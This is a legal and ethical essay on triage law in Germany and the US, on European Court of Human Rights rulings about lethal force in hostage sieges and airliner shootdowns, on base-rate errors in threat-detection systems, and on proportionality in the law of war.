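In December 2022 Germany's parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The section applied when an infectious disease contributed to a shortage of intensive care, according to *Germany*, the Library of Congress' summary of the later ruling on it. Doctors could allocate treatment only by a patient's "current and short-term probability" of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care normally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

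The section also banned what German lawyers call ex-post triage. Once a patient had a ventilator, doctors could not take it away to give it to someone else, even someone much more likely to survive.

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. The court rejected the first complaint because the doctors had not pointed to particular treatment decisions. They won on the second by six votes to two, as the Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association, reported. In an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the judges held that rules on how doctors allocate treatment restrict their freedom to practise, and that the federal parliament had no power to make these rules. Its power over infectious diseases covers fighting a pandemic,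 but section 5c dealt with a pandemic's consequences for hospitals, so it was void from the start.

The court did not decide whether the survival criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable in itself. The 2021 ruling still stands, so disabled patients are entitled to protection that no statute now gives them. The German constitution gives the states any power the federation lacks, so the states could legislate to provide that protection. The Library of Congress mentions a second route, in which the federal parliament would regulate the contracts between doctors and patients.

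Some doctors want no statute at all. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the medical journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, welcomed the order and argued that a law can never regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgment. But the 2021 ruling rested on evidence that the danger comes from individual judgment. The German Medical Association had told the court that "subjective elements" could enter such decisions, and DIVI had complained that legal uncertainty put an "unbearable" burden on doctors. A statute can leave the diagnosis to doctors while prohibiting them from considering certain facts.

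The states have been slow to fill the gap. After the 2021 ruling, Berlin's government said that only the federation could propose a triage law, as a member of the city's parliament recalled in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025). In December 2025, the government told another member, Catrin Wahlen, that the states had the power to legislate. It wanted the same rules in all 16 states, but they were still discussing whether and how to act together, according to its answer in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). In 2026, a uniform approach to triage was on the agenda of the GMK, the conference of the states' health ministers.

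Disability organisations had asked for uniform rules from the start. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of such organisations, reported fears in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that a patient's protection would depend on where she lived. The official disability commissioners also called for uniform rules in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). In April 2026 the alliance was still urging the states to legislate.

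### Crisis standards in the United States

American hospitals call their plans for such shortages crisis standards of care. The main legal limit on them is section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money and so covers nearly every hospital. In 2020 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services used this law to get several states to rewrite their plans. Alabama dropped a 2010 plan that appeared to let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Utah agreed that doctors should consider short-term survival instead of long-term life expectancy. Utah and Tennessee also told hospitals not to take a ventilator a patient had brought from home and give it to someone else.

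The department issued a more detailed regulation in May 2024. It bars hospitals from refusing treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because they think the patient will burden other people or that a disabled person's life is worth less. Hospitals may still refuse for a medical reason that does not discriminate. Texas and 16 other states sued over the regulation that September.

Both countries therefore moved towards short-term survival as the test. American officials could use an old statute, while the German court had to tell parliament to write a new one. The American rules also apply to shortages from any cause. They differ most from section 5c on withdrawing treatment, because the 2024 regulation does not forbid hospitals from moving their own ventilators from one patient to another. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, doctors would reassess each patient after 48 and 120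 hours, and could remove the ventilator from someone who was not improving enough if others were waiting.

### Two patients and one ventilator

Anna and Ben have the same lung infection, and the hospital has one free ventilator. Anna has a 60% chance of surviving with it and Ben has a 40% chance. Each will die without it. Suppose these figures are accurate, whether a doctor or an AI tool produced them.

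If Anna and Ben had arrived together, section 5c would have required doctors to give Anna the ventilator. In 100 such cases, about 60 patients would have survived, compared with 40 if doctors had always chosen the patient less likely to survive. Doctors could have taken a muscle disease into account if it made this infection more dangerous for Ben, but they would have broken the rule if they had marked him down because he uses a wheelchair or because his disease will shorten his life in 20 years' time.

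The Deutscher Behindertenrat opposes comparing patients' chances of survival, even when the comparison is accurate. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* accepts that doctors may ask whether a patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care. But if Anna and Ben both have one, the council wants the law to treat them as equals and forbid any ranking between them. Doctors would then need another way to choose, such as drawing lots, which Justice Baldwin recommended for lifeboats.

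Drawing lots treats the two patients as equals, but it would save about 50 patients in 100 cases, about ten fewer than the ranking. Under the ranking Ben has no chance of surviving, while with lots he has a 20% chance and Anna has 30%. People who didn't know which patient they would be might still prefer the ranking, because it gives them a 30% chance on average and lots give only 25%. But many disabled people already have a good idea which patient they would be, so they will not find this argument very persuasive.

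Now suppose Ben arrived yesterday and is already on the ventilator when Anna comes in. The odds are the same. Section 5c would have let Ben keep it, and Anna would die.

| Rule | Both arrive together | Ben is already on the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival, withdrawal allowed | Anna; about 60 in 100 survive | Anna; about 60 in 100 survive |
| § 5c | Anna; about 60 in 100 survive | Ben; about 40 in 100 survive |
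| Lots between patients with a real chance, withdrawal forbidden | Either; about 50 in 100 survive | Ben; about 40 in 100 survive |

The ban on withdrawal leads to about 20 more deaths in 100 cases of this kind, and it makes Ben's survival depend on when he fell ill. It could also tempt a doctor who thinks a patient like Anna will probably arrive tomorrow to withhold the ventilator from Ben today, because she won't be able to take it back. Withholding it saves more lives on average if the chance of such an arrival is above two thirds, since 60% of two thirds is 40%. But she would be leaving Ben to die while a ventilator was available, and a court would probably find that she had breached her duty to him.

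The total also doesn't show whose lives are lost. Moving the ventilator in 100 such cases saves about 60 people like Anna, but about 40 people like Ben die who would have recovered if the doctors had left them on it. Anna could then lose the ventilator to a patient who arrives the next day with a 70% chance. Each move wastes the treatment that the last patient has already had, and no one in the ward could count on finishing a course of treatment.

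### Is taking the ventilator away killing?

Lawyers who call it killing argue that Ben is alive with a 40% chance of recovery when the doctor disconnects him, and that he dies because she does. They see little difference between her act and that of the surgeons who cut the artery keeping Mary alive, which the English Court of Appeal treated as a positive act.

On this view, the two versions of the case involve different conflicts of duty. If Anna and Ben arrive together, the doctor has a duty to treat each of them but can treat only one. German criminal lawyers widely accept that she acts lawfully whichever of two equal duties she performs. If Ben is already on the ventilator, she has a duty to save Anna and a duty not to kill Ben. She can always obey the duty not to kill Ben by leaving him on the ventilator, so Anna's better odds do not release her from it.

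Other lawyers reply that a ventilator is only a way of giving treatment. Suppose the power fails and the doctor keeps Ben breathing by squeezing a bag by hand. If she stops to do the same for Anna, most people would say she stopped treating Ben, not that she killed him. It seems odd for the same choice to count as homicide because a motor was pumping the air. If ending treatment is an omission, the doctor again has two duties to treat and can perform only one, so she may choose Anna.

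Lord Goff treated withdrawing Anthony Bland's life support as an omission, which supports the first half of this reply. But Bland's doctors had no duty to continue a treatment that no longer did him any good, whereas Ben's treatment may well save his life. Calling its withdrawal an omission therefore doesn't make it lawful unless the doctor's duty to Ben ended when Anna arrived.

A German ruling leaves the same gap. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a lawyer who had advised a woman to cut her mother's feeding tube. The judges no longer relied on the distinction between acts and omissions, and asked instead whether the patient would have wanted treatment to end. The ruling therefore doesn't cover Ben, who wants his treatment to continue.

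The best argument for withdrawal is probably that Ben never had an unconditional claim to the ventilator. It belongs to a hospital that serves everyone, and the hospital could tell each patient on admission that treatment is a trial which doctors will review, as New York's guidelines proposed. Soobramoney's case gives this argument some support, since the judges saw rights to scarce treatment as shared with other patients. The argument also fits the common feeling that it would be worse to take a ventilator Ben had brought from home, even though the doctor would do the same thing. But Soobramoney was asking for treatment the hospital had never given him. And a patient who can't breathe can't realistically refuse the hospital's terms, so his agreement to a trial would carry little weight.

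In March 2020 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, held that a doctor may not lawfully end a treatment that is still medically justified in order to save someone else. It added that a doctor who did so after conscientious thought could expect some leniency. Section 5c later wrote the prohibition into a statute but did not settle whether a breach would be homicide. Since the 2025 order, section 5c no longer binds doctors (law firm Heuking, *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act*, 2025). If a doctor gave Ben's ventilator to Anna today, a criminal court would have to decide whether that was homicide.

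## Putting people at risk in order to save them

Police who storm a building to rescue hostages endanger the people they are trying to save, whereas a doctor who moved the ventilator from Ben to Anna would endanger one patient for the sake of another. Judges have been more willing to accept danger to the people being rescued, but they have also asked how well the police prepared for it.

### The test in Article 2

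Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids the state to kill intentionally, except by carrying out a death sentence. Its second paragraph, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), allows force that results in death if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make an arrest, prevent an escape, or put down a riot or insurrection.

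The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has broken the Convention, not whether a particular soldier committed a crime, so the "absolutely necessary" test is different from the plea of necessity that failed in *Dudley*. The court said that this test is stricter than the one for limits on rights such as privacy, and that the force must be strictly proportionate to its purpose. The second paragraph of Article 2 mainly describes when the state may use force that might kill someone as "an unintended outcome". The court said it would examine how officials planned an operation as well as what the people with guns did.

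The court decided *McCann* itself on the basis of how the operation was planned. On 6 March 1988 soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Officers had told the soldiers that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers saw what looked like sudden movements towards a detonator, and they shot to kill. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and their car contained no bomb, although their explosives were later found in Spain.

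The European Court of Human Rights blamed the authorities who had misinformed the soldiers, not the soldiers themselves. It held that a state may rely on an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. A soldier with experience of car bombs, but no expertise in explosives or radio, had looked at the parked car from outside and thought its aerial was out of place. He reported a suspected bomb, but the men who fired were told that there definitely was one. The court found that the authorities had passed on "working hypotheses" as certainties, which made the shooting almost unavoidable. The court also faulted them for giving too little thought to the possibility that the three were only on reconnaissance, and for letting the three cross the border instead of stopping them there.

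The court found a breach by ten votes to nine. The dissenting judges warned against hindsight, and argued that if the police had stopped the suspects at the border without enough evidence to hold them, the IRA could have tried again. Their argument is fair about the border but less convincing about the bomb, because the authorities didn't need hindsight to pass on that the bomb was only suspected.

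A later case concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber and shot in 2005. In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that it judges "good reasons" subjectively, from the position of the officer who fired. This protects an officer who acts on bad information. It also makes the people who supply the information more important, since the accuracy of the officer's belief will often depend on what they told him.

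### Gas in a Moscow theatre

On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, the security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Once the gas had knocked out the people controlling the explosives, a special squad stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious, and no bomb went off.

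More than 730 hostages survived. By the end of 2002, investigators had counted 129 dead, of whom 102 died at the theatre (three of them with gunshot wounds), 21 on the way to hospital and six in emergency rooms. Officials later revised the total. Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), seven judges unanimously accepted the storming and the use of gas but condemned the rescue that followed.

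Russia argued that the gas was harmless and that the hostages had died because they were ill or weakened by the siege. The court found it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages had died at almost the same time from earlier health problems, when none had died of illness during the siege. The gas was a primary cause of the deaths, so Russia had to justify using it.

The judges departed from the strict test and allowed officials some leeway where the matter lay far beyond the court's expertise, time was very short and officials had little control over events. This leeway covered the military side of the operation. They scrutinised the medical side more closely, because the authorities had about two days to prepare and controlled the area outside the theatre.

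The court accepted that there was a real and immediate risk of mass deaths and that storming looked like the "lesser evil". The applicants replied that the danger was smaller than Russia claimed, citing an expert estimate that the probability of a chain reaction among the bombs was between 3.7% and 14%. Even at 14%, a chain reaction that killed 900 people would mean 126 expected deaths, about as many as died in the rescue. But the attackers could also have set off the bombs together on purpose, or shot the hostages, so the expected deaths from waiting may have been far higher. The court asked what the authorities could reasonably have believed at the time, and did not calculate expected deaths.

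The applicants mainly objected that the gas affected hostages and terrorists alike. The court mentioned the German ruling on hijacked aircraft but thought the theatre case was different because the gas, unlike a bomb or a missile, "was not supposed to kill". It left the hostages "a high chance of survival", which depended on how well the authorities rescued them. The gas also made an explosion less likely. The court concluded that using it was not disproportionate.

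The court examined the dose less closely. The authorities had calculated it for an average person, although they knew that the hostages included children, old people and people with chronic illnesses. The judges said they could not assess it. The applicants told the court that in 1997 American officials had advised Peru against using a similar gas during a siege, because 400 hostages would need 1,000 doctors at once. At that ratio, Moscow would have needed more than 2,000 doctors.

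### The rescue outside the theatre

The authorities had prepared for an explosion, so they reinforced the hospitals mainly with surgeons rather than toxicologists. They stationed bulldozers near the theatre, where they got in the way of ambulances. Most medics did not know about the gas until they saw its effects. The court accepted that the security service might fear a leak beforehand, but saw no reason for secrecy once the gas was in the building. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes later, and nobody used that time to warn the medics or fetch more of the antidote, naloxone.

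Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke on their tongues or vomit. Nobody seems to have marked which of them had already had an injection. City buses took victims away with few or no medics, and one had a single paramedic for 22 people in critical condition. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while the hospital 20 metres from the theatre admitted far fewer than planned. About 60 of the dead showed no trace of medical help. The court held that Russia had breached Article 2 by preparing the rescue poorly. It held that the investigation also breached Article 2, partly because the security service never revealed the formula of the gas and officials had destroyed the crisis team's papers.

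The two parts of this judgment are hard to reconcile. The court accepted the use of gas because the hostages had a high chance of survival if the rescue went well, but it also found that the rescue plan had serious flaws from the start. If so, their real chance of survival when the gas was released was lower than it should have been. Those flaws count against the decision to use the gas, even if a better rescue was possible, because an official deciding whether to release a gas has to consider the ambulances and doctors that will actually be there. Otherwise a reckless plan could pass every test.

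### Tank shells at a school

On 1 September 2004 at least 32 attackers seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, during a ceremony for the first day of term. They held about 1,100 people, some 800 of them children, in a gymnasium they had rigged with explosives. On 3 September explosions in the gymnasium killed dozens of hostages, and the attackers shot at those who fled. The security forces then stormed the school. More than 330 people died in the siege.

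In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the judges again accepted the decision to use force, since mass killing had already begun, but they did not accept the choice of weapons. The security forces had fired eight tank shells and at least 28 charges from grenade launchers, and had used powerful flame-throwers. Russia said they used these weapons only after 6 p.m., when all the surviving hostages were out. The court found evidence that soldiers had fired such weapons while hostages and attackers were still together. Nobody had explained how, even after 6 p.m., the soldiers knew that no hostages remained in the rooms they were firing at. The judges could not say which deaths the soldiers had caused, but concluded that their fire had contributed to some.

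Russia tried to distinguish the theatre case by arguing that the gas used there had been indiscriminate, whereas its forces at Beslan had aimed precisely at the terrorists. The court took nearly the opposite view of both operations.

It also found that Russia had planned badly. The police had received warnings in August that militants intended to seize a civilian building in the region. After the attack, the authorities took about 30 hours to decide who belonged to the headquarters running the operation, and five members later testified that they had not taken part in its meetings. Firefighters had no protective gear and no instructions to keep engines near the school.

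Russian law did not specify which weapons the forces could use or require that force be absolutely necessary, and it gave them almost complete immunity. In *Finogenov* the Strasbourg court had excused similar vagueness because the siege was exceptional, but in the Beslan case it counted the vague law against Russia. The Strasbourg court therefore wants states to write rules on lethal force in advance, while the German court struck down a rule of that kind. The two positions are compatible because a state can write rules that restrict dangerous weapons without permitting anyone to kill innocent people.

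### Why gas but not a missile?

The court's explanation, that the hostages had a high chance of survival, accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. About one in seven hostages died in the theatre, while a missile would kill almost everyone on the aircraft. But this is a difference of degree. A gas that killed six in seven hostages would still leave each of them a chance of survival, and the court did not say how much risk would have been too much.

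It is more useful to compare each person's danger with and without the state's intervention. If a hostage in the theatre had more than a one-in-seven chance of dying without the gas, the gas improved her odds. Firing a missile at a plane when the probability of an attack is 20% makes the passengers' odds much worse, and even if an attack is certain, it does not improve their odds.

Another explanation is that the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered. The hostages could all have had reason to agree to it beforehand, although a frail child had less reason than a healthy adult. The applicants doubted that saving the hostages was the real aim and cited a prosecutor's statement that the operation was meant to protect Russia's international prestige, but the court was not persuaded.

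Intending to save hostages does not by itself make the use of force lawful. At Beslan, the security forces were trying to rescue the people they endangered, but their use of tank shells was still unlawful because the shells could hit children as easily as gunmen and left anyone they hit little chance of survival.

Suppose instead that the hostages in the theatre would be safe, but the terrorists were about to blow up the block of flats next door. Using the gas would kill the same number of hostages, but now to save strangers. Article 2 might still allow this, because it permits force in defence of "any person". It would be much harder to justify under the German object formula, because the state would be risking the hostages' lives only to save others. Now suppose that a fighter pilot could damage the airliner so that it had to land in a field, and that six passengers in seven would survive.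 If the passengers would otherwise die in the attack, this seems more like using gas to rescue the hostages than like shooting down the airliner, and even the German court might allow it if parliament had passed a suitable law.

A third explanation is that different courts decided the cases. The German judges reviewed a statute that would have applied to every future hijacking, under a constitution that makes dignity absolute. The Strasbourg judges reviewed a single past operation, under a treaty that allows some killing. That may explain why the Strasbourg judges were more lenient about the gas, but they did not approve shooting down an airliner. They said only that the hostages were not in the same desperate situation as passengers on a hijacked plane. It is still unclear how the Strasbourg court would judge the minister, although a 20% chance of an attack would be a weak basis for calling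 a missile "absolutely necessary".

The best explanation seems to combine the first two. A state has a strong case for endangering people when doing so improves each person's chance of survival. The gas may have done this, though a proper rescue would have made that much clearer. Firing a missile at an airliner full of passengers cannot improve their chances.

### How little the ground can know

All these comparisons assume that someone knows the odds. Vereinigung Cockpit, a German pilots' association, told the Federal Constitutional Court before its 2006 ruling that officials would have only vague information about a hijacked aircraft at best, even in ideal weather. Fighters can only come so close, and even if their pilots see the aircraft, they learn little about what is happening inside. Officials would generally have to guess at the hijackers' motives until the end. The association feared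 that ministers would give the order too early, because they would have to act before they knew enough.

An organisation of cabin crew added that news from the cabin has to reach the cockpit and then the ground through complicated, error-prone channels, and that the situation on board can change in seconds. The court found these accounts plausible and concluded that the minister would usually have to act on suspicion.

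The judges were less worried about uncertainty when only suspected attackers were on board, because those people had caused the uncertainty and could remove it by turning away. This reasoning assumes that an innocent pilot will notice and understand a warning, which pilots do not always do.

### Two airliners shot down by mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

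The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the equipment had worked. One operator had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas and linked it to the airliner. Investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. The ship sent warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the airliner's pilots never answered the others. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996 before the judges ruled.

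Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who had the right data and misread it, the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 may never have had it. The missile killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of 17 judges, unanimously held Russia responsible. The judges accepted that someone had intentionally fired the missile at the plane, "most likely in the mistaken belief that it had been a military aircraft", FlightGlobal reported.

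The missile came from a Buk launcher, a vehicle with its own radar. The judges accepted Dutch evidence that such a launcher, acting alone, could not distinguish a military aircraft from a civilian one, according to a court statement quoted by Dhaka Stream. They found that Russia had done nothing to verify the target or protect the people on board and had shown, in the words of the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), a "cavalier attitude" to civilians. *Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), by the Ukrainian legal organisation ULAG, adds that the weapon was so destructive that nobody on board could survive. In the court's view, whoever planned the attack should have arranged to check what kind of aircraft it was.

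An honest mistake counted in favour of the soldiers in Gibraltar but not Russia, probably because the soldiers had grounds for their belief, however poor, whereas in Russia's case nobody seems to have had a good reason to rule out an airliner. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) also faulted Russia for failing to reduce the risk that the launcher posed to civil aircraft. So if a state's equipment cannot establish a crucial fact, the state should establish it some other way or not fire. The ruling concerned an armed conflict, and the judges relied partly on the law of war, which has its own rules on precautions, but it would be odd if a minister in peacetime were allowed to check less.

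### When half the alarms are false

A system that can distinguish attacks from harmless flights may still mislead the minister, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that air traffic controllers raise an alert whenever an airliner leaves its route or stops answering the radio, and that one alert in 1,000 is a real attack. Suppose also that the system examines each alert and flags 99% of real attacks, but also 0.1% of harmless aircraft.

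In a million alerts, the system flags 990 of the 1,000 attacks and 999 of the 999,000 harmless aircraft, so about half the flagged aircraft are harmless. If the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless aircraft instead of 0.1%, false alarms rise to 9,990 and the probability that a flagged aircraft is attacking falls to about 9%.

| | False-alarm rate of 0.1% | False-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 990 | 990 |
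| Harmless aircraft flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
| Probability that a flagged aircraft is attacking | About 50% | About 9% |
| Recommendation under the 13% threshold | Shoot | Wait |

Both versions detect 99% of attacks, and a salesman could describe either as "99% accurate". A minister who hears that may think there is a 99% chance of an attack. With the better version, she would shoot down one harmless airliner for every real attacker. Under the 13% rule she should still shoot with that version, but wait with the other. The recommendation changes when the false-alarm rate passes about 0.66%.

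Designers could test the false-alarm rate, because airliners lose radio contact fairly often and nearly always for harmless reasons. If the system examined about 450 harmless alerts without wrongly flagging one, they could be roughly 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.66%. They can't test the detection rate this way, because there have been so few real attacks. The share of alerts that are real attacks is also a guess. If it is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, even the better version of the system would be right about only 9% of the aircraft it flags.

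Another check can make a large difference. Suppose an aircraft has a 50% chance of being an attacker, and a fighter pilot who inspects it judges correctly nine times in ten, whether it is hostile or harmless. The probability of an attack rises to about 90% if she reports signs of a hijacking and falls to about 10% if she sees nothing wrong, in which case the minister should wait under the 13% rule. This works only if the pilot's errors are independent of the system's, and the evidence in the German case suggests that a real inspection would be less reliable. But even a fairly unreliable check could save most of the harmless aircraft, though it would miss some real attacks.

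These courts' reasoning supports some requirements for how software should report its confidence, though none of them ruled on that question. The figure on the minister's screen should be the probability that this particular aircraft is attacking, after allowing for how rare attacks are, and not the detection rate, which is the share of real attacks the system flags. If the system relies on a report of a suspected weapon on board, the word "suspected" should still be there when the report reaches her, as it should have been in Gibraltar. The screen should also show which checks nobody has made, such as speaking to the cockpit.

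A minister with four minutes cannot read a page of caveats, but a single percentage can hide the most important doubt. If somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 alerts is a real attack, the better system should report a probability of 9% to 50%. The 13% threshold lies inside that range, so the recommendation to shoot depends on the exact share of alerts that are real attacks, which nobody knows. A minister who can see this has a reason to ask the fighter pilot to look again before deciding.

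## Civilian deaths in war: what proportionality allows

In wartime, a commander may lawfully order an attack that she knows will kill civilians. The law of war forbids targeting civilians and launching attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. But it permits some killings that would probably be crimes if a police officer committed them in peacetime.

### Why war is different

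Most of the peacetime rulings, including *Dudley* and the German judgment on hijacked aircraft, did not rule on killing in war. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state at war depart from Article 2 for deaths that result from lawful acts of war.

The law allows some foreseen civilian deaths mainly because armies fight in and around towns, so a ban on all such deaths would amount to a ban on fighting. The United Nations Charter already forbids most wars, yet states still fight them, and a rule that no army could follow would probably protect nobody. A complete ban would also reward a defender for storing rockets beside a school, since the enemy could never lawfully attack them. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, prohibits using civilians as shields in this way. Under the Protocol, one side's violation does not release the other from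 its duties to those civilians.

The permission is harder to defend because both sides have it. An army that invades its neighbour without excuse may kill civilians near a bridge on the same terms as the defending army. The usual reply is that nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, so a permission reserved for the side in the right would restrain neither. That is a good reason to have one rule for both sides, but it doesn't show that the invader has done no wrong to the people who die near the bridge.

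The law of war therefore gives commanders a kind of standing authority to cause the deaths of innocent third parties whenever stated conditions are met. Germany's parliament could not give its defence minister the same kind of authority over airline passengers in peacetime.

### The rules for an attack

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding, still applies to all three. Israel's Supreme Court has held that customary law includes the proportionality rule.

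Under the Protocol, a commander who plans an attack has these duties:

1. She may attack only military objectives. An object is one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. She may also attack enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting.
2. She must do everything feasible to verify that the target is one of these. If in doubt about a person, she must treat him as a civilian, and if in doubt about a school or a house, she must presume that the enemy is not using it for military action.
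3. She must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, she must pick the one that endangers civilians least.
4. She must not attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
5. She must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

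Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives. Article 57 lists the other duties as precautions. One of these, the ban on excessive harm, is known as proportionality in attack and also appears in Article 51(5)(b).

Suppose a colonel wants to destroy a depot that holds 200 rockets and is next door to a bakery. Her staff expect a strike at noon to kill 12 civilians and a strike at 3 a.m. to kill two. If the rockets will still be there at night, she must wait, even if 12 deaths would not have been excessive. If a smaller bomb would destroy the depot and kill only one person, she must use it. She must still ask whether one death is excessive.

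Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues for this order, with proportionality as a last safeguard after every feasible precaution. The ICRC's casebook lists proportionality before precautions. The order makes little legal difference because the colonel must satisfy both, but it could matter a good deal in practice. An officer who starts by asking whether 12 deaths are acceptable may never ask what would happen if the attack took place at 3 a.m.

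The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean a court judges the colonel by what she could reasonably have known beforehand. If a family had secretly moved into the bakery that evening, their deaths would not by themselves make the attack unlawful. The European Court of Human Rights judged the soldiers in Gibraltar much the same way.

### Weighing deaths against military advantage

The minister's AI system compares lives with other lives, but the colonel has to weigh lives against the destruction of rockets. Destroying the rockets may save her soldiers or people in a town, but the rule doesn't require an attack to save anyone. Bombing a bridge to cut off the enemy's fuel may be lawful even if it kills three civilians walking across and nobody can point to anyone it saves.

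The law of war is also stricter than the minister's system in that it forbids targeting civilians, however many lives that would save. Suppose bombing a residential district until the enemy surrendered would kill 10,000 civilians and save 100,000. A system that minimised expected deaths would recommend the bombing, but Article 51(2) forbids it because civilians would be the target.

Saving civilians may not count as a military advantage. If enemy soldiers flew a hijacked airliner at an office building in wartime, the 1,000 people in the building would have no military importance. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, said the advantage lay in protecting "combatants and civilians", which would let a commander count the people in the building. On a narrower reading, she would need to show some effect on the fighting.

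The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against rockets, bridges or enemy officers. Two honest colonels could disagree about whether five deaths are too many for destroying one depot, and a court would probably accept either view. Military lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, which excludes absurd answers but leaves many others. The rule is vague because the same depot may be worthless one week and decisive the next. This vagueness makes the rule easiest to enforce when the harm is grossly excessive.

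### A sniper on his porch

For years Israel's armed forces had killed suspected members of Palestinian armed groups in planned strikes, some of which also killed people nearby. The Public Committee Against Torture, which had earlier petitioned against the security service's interrogators, asked the Supreme Court to ban the strikes. The court ruled in December 2006 (HCJ 769/02, reproduced in the ICRC's casebook). Aharon Barak, who again wrote the main judgment, concluded that such strikes are legal in some cases and illegal in others.

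Barak treated the suspects as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. In his view, people take a direct part if they drive ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, plan an attack, or send others to carry one out, but not if they sell the fighters food or medicine. A civilian who fought once and then gave it up regains his protection, but a member of an armed group who is only resting between attacks does not.

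The army must also meet four requirements:

- It needs thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he does, and the burden of proof on it is heavy.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too much risk to soldiers' lives.
- It must arrange an independent investigation after the strike.
- Any harm to innocent people nearby must be proportionate.

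Barak took the requirement to prefer arrest from Israeli domestic law. It makes the rule for these strikes more like the rule for police. He thought arrest might be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

To explain proportionality, Barak described a sniper who shoots at soldiers or civilians from his porch. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit an innocent neighbour or passer-by. They may not bomb the building from the air if that would harm scores of residents and people in the street. Barak said the hard cases lie between these two examples, and each needs meticulous examination.

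The example is less informative than it looks because the weapon changes along with the number of victims. If soldiers can stop the sniper with a rifle, the duty to minimise civilian harm already forbids the bomb, whether or not scores of casualties would be excessive. The case is harder if only a bomb will stop him and it will kill five neighbours. Barak did not say how many deaths would be excessive in that case, or how many people the sniper was likely to kill.

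Unlike the interrogators in the 1999 case, the army did not have to plead necessity, because the law of war already provided general rules.

### Estimates and cut-offs

An air force that plans thousands of strikes needs more guidance than the word "excessive" provides, so some armed forces use numbers. American planners use software that draws on imagery and other data to estimate "collateral damage", their term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. They also have tables showing how many people are likely to be in an area. The estimates often leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects, which matters when the target is a rocket depot.

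The United States also set casualty thresholds, formally called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A threshold is the largest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept without asking a superior. Dorsey dates the measure to 2011 and reports that the Pentagon had dropped it from official doctrine by 2018. Some thresholds were zero, and one in Iraq was reportedly as high as 30.

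A threshold of this kind determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. Suppose the colonel's threshold is five. She has the authority to approve a strike expected to kill four civilians, but the strike would still be unlawful if the only target were a sentry with a rifle. A strike expected to kill six must go to a general, who may lawfully approve it if the target is important enough.

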